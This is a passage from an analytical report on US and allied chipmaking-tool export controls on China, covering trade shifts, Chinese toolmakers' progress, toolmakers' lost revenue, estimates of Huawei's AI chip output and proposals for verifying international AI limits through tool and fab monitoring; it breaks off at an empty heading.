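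Trade data give the best evidence on the foreign replacements. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products elsewhere and of uncontrolled products to China. American exports of tools did not change significantly, while those from the other countries rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the EU and 65 per cent for Japan. A stricter test, which allows for shifts in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, still implies a rise of about 37 per cent.

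The paper attributes this to Chinese buyers turning to other suppliers. That is plausible for Japanese etchers, but it cannot explain most of the European rise, because ASML dominates European tool exports and no American company makes a scanner that could replace ASML's. Stockpiling is a better explanation for the European rise. The data also record where a machine was shipped from rather than who sold it, so the 94 per cent rise in exports from Singapore must include machines from Applied Materials and KLA.

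Dry etching offers a rough test of whether China's policy alone was enough to make its fabs buy Chinese tools. After Washington dropped its control on many etchers in 2016, Chinese fabs could buy American ones fairly freely for several years. If the policy had been enough, sales of Chinese etchers should have taken off, but figures from CSET imply that Chinese firms had only about 2 per cent of the world market for dry etchers in 2019. By 2024 they had 11 per cent.

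Part of that rise came from the growth of Chinese demand. China bought a little over a fifth of the world's chipmaking tools in 2019 and about two-fifths in 2024. If Chinese firms sold only at home, and China's share of etcher purchases was typical, their share of the Chinese market was:

2019: 2 / 0.22 = about 9 per cent

2024: 11 / 0.41 = about 27 per cent

Chinese makers of etching machines roughly tripled their share of the home market in five years, after gaining little from years of state support. This is the best sign that the controls sped up China's toolmaking, but it isn't proof, because Chinese etching machines were improving anyway and a second round of state funding began in 2019.

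### Chinese tools by class

Chinese tools reached 35 per cent of the home market in 2025, above an official target of 30 per cent, according to the industry association's figures reported in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Deloitte China also gives 35 per cent. The French research firm Yole puts the share at 23.2 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2021, and expects it to reach 39 per cent by 2030.

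Company accounts favour Yole. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives 2025 revenues for NAURA, AMEC, the deposition specialist Piotech and the cleaning-tool maker ACM Research. Extending the nine-month figures for NAURA and Piotech to a full year, and leaving out NAURA's battery and solar business, the four sold about $7.5 billion of chipmaking tools:

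share of the Chinese market = 7.5 / 55.9 = 13 per cent

The other Chinese toolmakers would together have to sell another $12 billion, far more than the four leaders sell, for the total to reach 35 per cent. They would need about $5.5 billion to reach 23 per cent, which is easier to believe. The higher figure may be a share of machines rather than of money, which would raise it because Chinese tools are cheaper. Unpublished sales by Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries could also explain some of the difference.

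All these totals combine classes that differ widely. The second column below applies the same two-fifths calculation to CSET's world shares. The third gives shares from the industry association and the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, as reported by TrendForce and Tom's Hardware.

| Type of tool | Chinese firms' world share, 2024 | Implied share of Chinese purchases | Domestic share reported for 2025 |
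|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | About 27% | Over 40% |
| Wafer polishing | Almost 11% (2023) | About 26% | |
| Deposition, all kinds | 7% | About 17% | Over 40% |
| Atomic layer deposition | Under 1% | Under 3% | |
| Testers for complex chips | 5% | About 12% | |
| Inspection and measurement | | | About 25% |
| Lithography other than EUV | Negligible | Negligible | About 18% |
| EUV | None | None | None |

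Chinese firms have done best with machines that treat the whole wafer at once, and worst with machines that form an image, measure tiny errors or build a film one layer of atoms at a time (atomic layer deposition). Making advanced chips depends heavily on these last three types, so Chinese fabs still import most of them.

Broad categories of equipment can be misleading. In test equipment, for example, Chinese firms have 69 per cent of the world market for testers of simple components, but only 5 per cent for testers of complex processors.

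The reported 18 per cent share for Chinese lithography firms looks too high if it is a share of spending. ASML alone sold China about €8 billion of machines in 2025, so Chinese firms would need sales of at least $2 billion to reach 18 per cent, more than AMEC's entire revenue. The figure may include simple machines for packaging and older chips.

There is little reliable information about which nodes Chinese tools are used for. Allen found in 2024 that Chinese firms sold tools almost exclusively for older chips. The boldest later claims are about AMEC, whose chairman, Gerald Yin, says it has installed more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines. *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, says fabs use AMEC's etchers for advanced chips. The Chinese news site Jiemian reported that a 5-nanometre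 AMEC etcher had entered validation at TSMC, but validation is a trial, so TSMC may not use the machine in production. SMIC probably has some Chinese tools on its 7-nanometre lines, but it doesn't publish how many or for which steps.

Beijing is now pushing fabs harder to buy Chinese equipment. Van Gerven's *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026) notes that the government reportedly approves expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) describes a higher target. A quota guarantees orders for Chinese toolmakers, so their market share no longer shows whether fabs think their machines are good. Lower profit margins suggest that toolmakers are competing hard for those orders. AMEC, NAURA and ACM Research all reported lower gross margins in 2025, which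 an analyst at the investment bank Needham blamed on Chinese toolmakers undercutting one another.

### Immersion scanners

Immersion DUV machines matter most for the MATCH Act, but there is little public information about the Chinese ones. The only notable share of lithography sales held by China's main lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, in 2024 was 4 per cent of the world market for i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light and print features a few hundred nanometres wide. The Chinese immersion scanner that SMIC and Huawei are testing still relies on Zeiss lenses.

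Claims about the next few years come from people with an interest in them. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the state newspaper Global Times that Chinese lithography would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. ASML also has a reason to emphasise Chinese progress, because a ban looks futile if Chinese toolmakers are catching up quickly. The published accounts include little about the scanner's overlay, hourly output or downtime, which would show whether a fab could depend on it.

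Dassen's prediction is nevertheless reasonable. If Chinese fabs could no longer buy foreign immersion scanners, a Chinese supplier would face no competition at home, and SMIC would have to accept faults it would not tolerate today. But Huawei already gives the Chinese effort money and test customers. Making lenses and precise stages seems to be the harder problem, and extra orders solve that only slowly.

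Those who want tighter controls worry more about the years before China can build a good scanner of its own. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) concentrates on the AI chips that SMIC and Huawei make with ASML's older immersion scanners. Continued sales also give Chinese engineers machines to study and take apart. A ban could lead China to build a good scanner sooner and still leave it with fewer scanners until then. Which effect matters more depends partly on how important the next few years are for AI.

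### What the toolmakers lost

Foreign toolmakers earned more in China after the controls began, mostly because customers bought early. Allen found that Chinese sales of the three big American firms grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, counting an estimate for the last. The decline came in 2025:

| Company | Revenue from China, fiscal 2025 | Share of revenue | Share a year earlier |
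|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $8.53 billion | 30% | 37% |
| Lam Research | $6.21 billion | 34% | 42% |
| KLA | $4.01 billion | 33% | 43% |
| ASML (machines only) | About €8.1 billion | 33% | 41% |

Tokyo Electron depended on China even more. It earned over 40 per cent of its revenue there in fiscal 2025 and expected about 35 per cent the following year.

Applied has given the best indication of what the controls themselves cost. Its finance chief said they had closed off about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. If Applied would have sold as well in the closed part as it did in the rest, and the closed part was 20 per cent, then:

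lost revenue = 8.53 / 0.8 − 8.53 = about $2.1 billion, or 7 per cent of total revenue

In October 2025 Applied warned of another $600 million loss in fiscal 2026 from the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, according to DQIndia's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom*. Washington suspended that rule the next month, so much of the loss may never have happened.

American factories lost more business in China than American companies did. Direct US tool shipments to China fell 34 per cent in 2025 to about $2 billion, although the three firms earned $19 billion in China that year. Allen found that the ratio of their Chinese equipment sales to American exports rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024. More of the machines now come from Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese imports of Malaysian tools more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion.

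It is less clear whether lost sales have reduced research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared chip companies' research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after the controls of 2019 and 2022. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), it found no negative effect across thirty firms. But toolmakers' Chinese sales were still rising in those years, so the study could not test the effect of a fall in those sales.

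ASML is now going through such a fall. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that China's share of its machine sales dropped from 36 per cent to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and blames stricter controls. ASML gave another reason in January, when it called the previous few years abnormally high. It expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue for the whole year. Combined with its January sales forecast, that gives:

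| ASML's revenue, including service | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| China | €9.5 billion | €6.8–7.8 billion |
| Everywhere else | €23.2 billion | €27.2–31.2 billion |
| Total | €32.7 billion | €34–39 billion |

On these figures, ASML loses €1.7–2.7 billion in China and gains €4–8 billion elsewhere, mainly because chipmakers are expanding to meet demand for AI chips. Without the controls, ASML might have made some of the lost Chinese sales as well, but a company short of parts loses less by turning a customer away.

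Dassen told investors in 2024 that ASML's forecasts depended on how many wafers the world needed, not on which country made them. Allen quotes this as evidence that controls shift sales between countries more than they reduce them. That holds only while every fab has to buy from the same few toolmakers. If Chinese fabs equipped with Chinese machines take orders from fabs in Taiwan or Europe, ASML loses sales there too.

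### Retaliation with minerals

Beijing has responded to the controls by restricting minerals that foreign industry gets mainly from China. Each of these steps came soon after a new American or allied rule:

- **July 2023:** Days after the Dutch government published its controls on scanners, China announced export licences for gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses.
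- **December 2024:** The day after the new American tool controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo from the same day, remarked on how quickly China had responded.
- **October 2025:** Ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries, China announced licences for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. Officials would review sales for making advanced chips, or the tools for them, case by case.

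The last measure, which was also the most effective, copied the American method of claiming jurisdiction over foreign products, with a far lower threshold than the usual American 25 per cent. In November 2025 China suspended it for a year, and Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries. Tariffs were part of the same truce, so the mineral controls may not have been the only reason for Washington's decision, but Beijing had shown that it could hurt the United States in response to a new control.

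Mineral controls have the same weaknesses as tool controls. After the 2024 ban, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, probably because traders were rerouting Chinese metal. Foreign buyers also look for substitutes. Albertson and colleagues cite a study which found that China's 2010 cut in rare earth exports led to a surge of innovation and exports in industries outside China that use rare earths. Fifteen years later those industries still depended on Chinese rare earths, which is why the October 2025 threat worked.

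## What the controls have done to China's output of AI chips

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in 2025 that the tool controls had impeded advanced Chinese production "with some success" but had significant gaps. IAPS calls the controls highly effective and says that in 2026 China will make only 1–2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies.

The IAPS figure makes sense only as a measure of computing power, not as a count of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, or about one to four. Nvidia's chips are several times more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider.

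### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

IAPS does not show a calculation. Its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* takes its figures for Chinese production from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, whose range for 2026 is also 1–2 per cent, so the two are probably the same estimate.

The institute's working is public. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, converted other analysts' forecasts for Huawei into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best chip in 2025. The forecasts for 2026 ran from 62,000 to 160,000, against 6.89 million for all American companies:

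low share = 62,000 / 6.89 million = 0.9 per cent

high share = 160,000 / 6.89 million = 2.3 per cent

"American" here refers to the designer. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan.

Other estimates for 2026 are mostly higher. They include one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by former National Security Council official Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, and one in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

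| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese output | Compared with | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson and colleagues | Huawei: 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | All American companies | 0.9–2.3% |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei: 1 million chips | Nvidia: 6.75 million chips | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Huawei: 2 million chips | Nvidia: 6.75 million chips | About 4% |
| CNAS | All of China: 390,000 H200-equivalents | Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia | 1.7% |
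| Epoch AI | Huawei: 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents | 3.8% |

CNAS did not compare its figure with Nvidia's output, but the figure can be compared with Epoch AI's because the H200 and H100 have the same processing power.

Estimates for 2025 differ even on the number of chips. That June the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, put Huawei's output at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, compared with 4.5 million for Nvidia. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption and called it double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its figure three months earlier. In computing power, those 800,000 chips came to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Adamson and colleagues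 put Huawei's output of computing power at 1–4 per cent of the combined output of all American companies.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each analyst counts. Nvidia makes 63 per cent of American AI computing power, according to Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, so Epoch AI's estimate becomes:

Huawei's share of the American total = 3.8 × 0.63 = 2.4 per cent

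The brokerage Bernstein estimates that other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, made about half as many chips as Huawei in 2025. If that ratio holds for computing power in 2026, China's total will be about 3.6 per cent of America's. IAPS's range therefore looks somewhat low.

Estimates of America's lead also depend on how computing power is measured. Nvidia's newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate than using 8-bit ones. Khan and colleagues estimate that, without exports or smuggling, American companies would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if they used 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they used 4-bit ones. All these comparisons are also based on the chips' advertised speeds. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's advertised processing power, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found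 that it achieved only 60 per cent of the H100's performance.

Some reports count dies, the individual pieces of silicon, instead of finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some already in stock. Huawei's 910C chip needs two dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for at most 800,000 of those chips.

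The estimates are less independent than they look in the table. CNAS averaged figures from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, Adamson and colleagues also used both, and Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for its forecasts of Chinese memory production. The estimates rest mainly on SemiAnalysis's model of the factories and on what people who know Huawei's plans have told journalists. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million does match a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei itself expects to ship. Most of these authors also argue for keeping the controls, and a low figure helps their case that Huawei is no reason to sell China better American chips.

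### From no EUV to fewer good chips

SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it prints the finest layers of an AI chip in several passes with immersion DUV, which takes longer. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

Extra steps also add defects, which hurt large chips most. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

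yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of the dies work in a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's AI chips fall in between:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Main year of production | 2025 | 2026 |
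| Area of each die | About 665 mm² | About 400 mm² |
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

The 18 per cent is close to the top of the 5 to 20 per cent range that Adamson and colleagues give for Ascend yields. The table also shows why Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950, even though each 950 has less processing power than a 910C.

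SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced lines could start 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, the Ascend takes up at most 20,000 of them. If SMIC used that many for the 950 and packaging spoiled one chip in five, then:

chips per year = 20,000 × 12 × 25 × 0.8 = 4.8 million

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Ascend 950s a year |
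|---|---|
| None | 4.8 million |
| 10,000 wafers a month instead of 20,000 | 2.4 million |
| Packaging spoils two chips in five instead of one | 3.6 million |
| Phone-chip yield of 50% instead of 70% | 1.8 million |
| Phone-chip yield of 90% instead of 70% | 10.1 million |

The result depends most on the defect rate, because yield falls exponentially as it rises. Lowering the assumed phone-chip yield by less than a third cuts the estimated number of AI chips by more than 60 per cent. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the true defect rate, so any estimate of how many Ascend dies SMIC can make is very uncertain.

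Adamson and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes, have yields of 60 to 80 per cent. A 60 per cent yield on an 800-square-millimetre die implies 0.06 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, SMIC would get about 10.6 million Ascend 950s from the same wafers, so its extra defects reduce its output by more than half. Multi-patterning explains only some of those defects, since TSMC also has far more experience and can buy better tools of every kind.

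The dies that do work are also weaker. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

But a shortage of scanners has probably not limited wafer output. At an illustrative rate of 3,500 wafers a month per scanner, producing 60,000 wafers a month takes about 17 immersion scanners, and China bought about 170 between 2022 and 2024. SMIC has therefore been able to make up for some of its defective chips by processing more wafers.

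The number of chips in the example is also three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so something else must be limiting production.

### High-bandwidth memory

Patel and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. A 910C needs eight stacks of it. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, mostly from Samsung, and the memory maker CXMT would produce about 2.2 million in 2026:

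chips from the foreign stacks = 13 million / 8 = 1.6 million

chips from CXMT's 2026 output = 2.2 million / 8 = 275,000

The United States announced its memory controls in December 2024 and gave companies a month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks in that month.

Memory stacks have their own yield problem, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. As an illustration, if each of eight layers bonds correctly 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of stacks work, but if that rate falls to 95 per cent, only 66 per cent do.

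Timing affects the forecast for 2026 even more. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each figure only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, its estimate of how many Ascends Chinese memory could support in 2026 would be almost a million instead of 240,000.

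Huawei has partly avoided the shortage with the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. The chip suits the first stage of running an AI model, when it reads the user's request, better than the second, when it writes the answer. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory in 2025 as unsuitable for leading models, which is one reason why its forecast for 2026 was so low. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the type of memory. The last two columns convert its numbers into computing power:

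| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.5% |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |

Over two-fifths of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. Without that memory, Huawei's output would fall from 2.4 to about 1.4 per cent of the American total, which is within IAPS's range. Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as speculative.

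### What each control contributed

If a memory shortage limits Huawei in 2026, the control with the most immediate effect is the one on memory, a component, rather than any control on chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The 5 million would have the computing power of about 4 million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. That estimate assumes SMIC's yields are as good as SemiAnalysis thinks. Adamson and colleagues are more pessimistic about Chinese logic chips. After adjusting for quality and yield, they put the advanced capacity of the United States and its partners in 2025 at 170 to 180 times China's. But much of that capacity makes chips for phones and computers, and the study's yield figures predate Huawei's smaller dies.

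Tool controls affect the memory supply less directly. The ban on foreign memory would do little if CXMT could quickly make enough of its own, and the United States has controlled the tools for stacking memory since December 2024. But CXMT stockpiled equipment before then, and in September 2025 it could still buy advanced Japanese tools for making the vertical connections in the stack. Its slow start may be due as much to inexperience as to a lack of equipment.

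Another control bars Chinese companies from having AI chips made abroad. Huawei evaded it through a company called Sophgo, which ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC. These gave Huawei 2.9 million Ascend dies, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. According to Adamson and colleagues, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip by late 2025 had found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Because Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 came largely from Taiwan, it is poor evidence about Chinese fabs or that the tool controls failed. Similarly, a fall in output once the stockpile runs out would not mean that SMIC had got worse.

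Controls on finished chips affect how much computing power China has, though they don't reduce Chinese production. In January 2026 Washington began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, and CNAS calculated that China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 of them under the new limit, more than twice its own expected output for the year. Chinese customs then blocked the imports, so part of China's shortage of AI chips in 2026 was Beijing's own choice. According to the newsletter AI Central, the US commerce secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

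The tool controls should matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Much of that second gap exists because SMIC lacks EUV and is therefore limited to processes of the 5–7 nanometre class. Khan and colleagues also make a low forecast for China, but only if the allies keep and strengthen the controls on scanners and on etching and deposition tools.

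### Evidence that the controls have failed

In September 2023, soon after Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote for SemiAnalysis that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". Two years later, Patel and colleagues judged that the controls had constrained Chinese production. Both judgements are reasonable, because the first was about whether SMIC could make a 7-nanometre chip and the second about how many AI chips China could make. The German broadcaster DW compares SMIC's 7-nanometre processors to ones that TSMC released in 2018.

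Chinese capacity has also grown quickly. SMIC's quarterly revenue first exceeded $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when the company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. But SMIC attributed the unexpectedly strong demand to controllers, specialised memory and power-management chips, which mostly don't need advanced nodes. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue was seven times as high as a year earlier, partly because a worldwide shortage had raised memory prices.

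SMIC's growth on advanced lines is better evidence of gaps in the tool controls, since each new line needs machines that SMIC mostly cannot buy from Chinese firms. Huawei is building fabs too, and SemiAnalysis estimates that its network spent $7.3 billion on tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Demand still exceeds supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The 960 will go on sale in 2027, and Huawei still trails Nvidia's best, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia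 AI chip reign* (2026).

Huawei also plans to get around the lack of EUV by stacking two or more layers of transistors, to fit more on a chip without finer printing. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. The Dutch firm Besi, a leading supplier, made 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Controls designed around lithography could therefore miss an important part of China's progress. Stacking is much harder for large chips, though. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work but only 1 per cent of two-layer chips with 800-square-millimetre dies, even if the bonding never failed. Huawei does not expect to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030.

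Chinese AI models are the least informative evidence about the controls on chipmaking tools, though they are the best-known evidence against the controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its famous model on a few thousand of Nvidia's H800s and changed its methods to cope with the chip's slower links. That shows what good engineers can do with limited hardware, but the chips were American-designed and made by TSMC. When DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint.

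### Effects on the Chinese military

The US government justified the controls mainly by citing the military uses of advanced computing, but there is far less evidence about the controls' effect on China's military than about their effect on its chip production.

CNAS cites a CSET study of companies that had won more than one AI-related contract from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. This finding supports Washington's concern about military-civil fusion, but it doesn't show that the export controls have made any military system worse.

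The army is also likely to be among the last to run short of chips. An order for 15,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips would be 1 per cent of what the company should make in 2026, and Beijing could put that order first. Some military work does not need advanced chips. When the Commerce Department blocked Intel's sales to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, it said it believed the centres' machines were already being used for work on nuclear explosives. The chips in those machines are now more than ten years old.

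The controls could still hurt the military indirectly. If Chinese companies lack the computing power to train the best models or run them at scale, the army has weaker commercial technology to adapt. This is plausible for uses such as cyberattacks and intelligence analysis, where the army might want the most capable general-purpose model available. Confirming this would require evidence such as cancelled projects, military tenders that accept inferior chips, or tests of the systems themselves. The main studies of the controls contain no such evidence. They estimate China's shortage of chips and assume that it weakens the army.

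## The place of toolmaking in proposals for international limits on AI

The small number of toolmakers also interests researchers who want to limit AI everywhere, not just in China. They think AI may become so dangerous that governments, including those of the United States and China, agree to restrict its development. Each government would then want proof that the others were complying. If nearly all AI chips come from a few fabs that depend on a few toolmakers, inspectors would have few places to watch.

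The United States and China have taken diplomatic steps on AI but have not agreed to limit how much computing power a country may build. In September 2026 they arranged a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

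### From tools to computing power

A country needs advanced tools to build an advanced fab, an advanced fab to make AI chips, and many thousands of those chips to train a leading model. The number of items to monitor grows along this chain. The table combines ASML's count of its scanners with figures from Ansari and from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares plans for enforcing AI agreements.

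| Step | What inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|
| EUV scanners | One maker, 314 machines running |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three main makers |
| Fabs for chips below 14 nm | Fewer than two dozen in 2023 |
| AI chips | About 20 million |
| Data centres of all kinds | 335–1,325 above 10 megawatts; 10,000–30,000 above 0.1 megawatts |

The last two rows show why inspectors would rather not start with the chips. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of any agreement to fail as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips. If inspectors tracked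 every new chip from the fab onwards, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

A missed tool would matter far more than a missed chip, however. On the illustrative figures used earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950, one immersion scanner could print enough wafers for:

3,500 wafers a month × 12 × 25 chips × 0.8 = 840,000 chips a year

Hiding one scanner would not be enough to run a secret fab, which would also need every other kind of chipmaking tool and a supply of memory. Inspectors would still have to account for nearly all the scanners.

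*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a concentrated and secretive supply chain also makes it difficult to establish whether a chip contains only what its designer intended. It suggests using neutral third-party verifiers. If the Chinese government let Taiwanese fabs make its chips under a treaty, it would probably want such a check in case someone had added a hidden off-switch.

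### What the proposals would do with tools

Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track the production of chips but only two would control exports of tools.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty under which members could normally sell one another AI chips, with an international body tracking each sale. Members would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council to sell one another the tools for making those chips, and the council would consider whether the buyer might divert the tools or leave the treaty. Sales of chips or tools to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about tools because AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can produce them for many. Without the stricter rule, a country could join, build up a chip industry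 and then withdraw.

The draft does not restrict trade between members in tools for making other advanced chips. That distinction would be hard to apply, because the same scanner can print both phone processors and AI chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of equipment and components. Its first tier would include EUV scanners, ion implanters, inspection tools, and the optics and lasers inside scanners. Lower tiers would cover supplies such as masks and pure gases, and the machines that bond and stack chips. Firms would have to declare every transfer, and inspectors would compare the declarations with what they found at suppliers and fabs. A firm that cheated could lose access to the registered items.

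In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess whether measures to monitor and restrict chipmaking are ready to use. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. They see no technical obstacle to watching for new fabs or to using satellite images and electricity consumption to confirm that a fab has closed. They expect controls on EUV machines and materials, and inspections of working fabs, to need significant further work. One of their plans would halt production of new AI chips worldwide and let rivals verify the halt without trusting each other.

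A closed fab is easier to verify than a working one, but closing it would also stop production of chips that aren't for AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an estimate that the best AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all chips at the most advanced nodes. Their share of wafers would be higher because AI chips are large, but a general shutdown would still cut off the supply of new phones and computers.

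These plans rely heavily on EUV. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the EUV scanner for their register, though they leave the list open, and Barnett and colleagues use it as their example of equipment to control. A register that left out immersion scanners, which are far more numerous, would miss the machines that SMIC uses to make Huawei's AI chips.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, focuses more on what governments should do before any treaty. He calls the narrow supply chain "a governance asset" and expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold. If chipmaking spread to many more countries, he thinks this would be hard to reverse. At a minimum, he recommends allowing tools to go only to places that would probably accept verification later.

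That advice is easiest to apply to countries without advanced fabs. China already has them, and Barnett expects any agreement to depend on the United States and China. A rule against equipping a country that might refuse inspection leaves open how to persuade that country to accept it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

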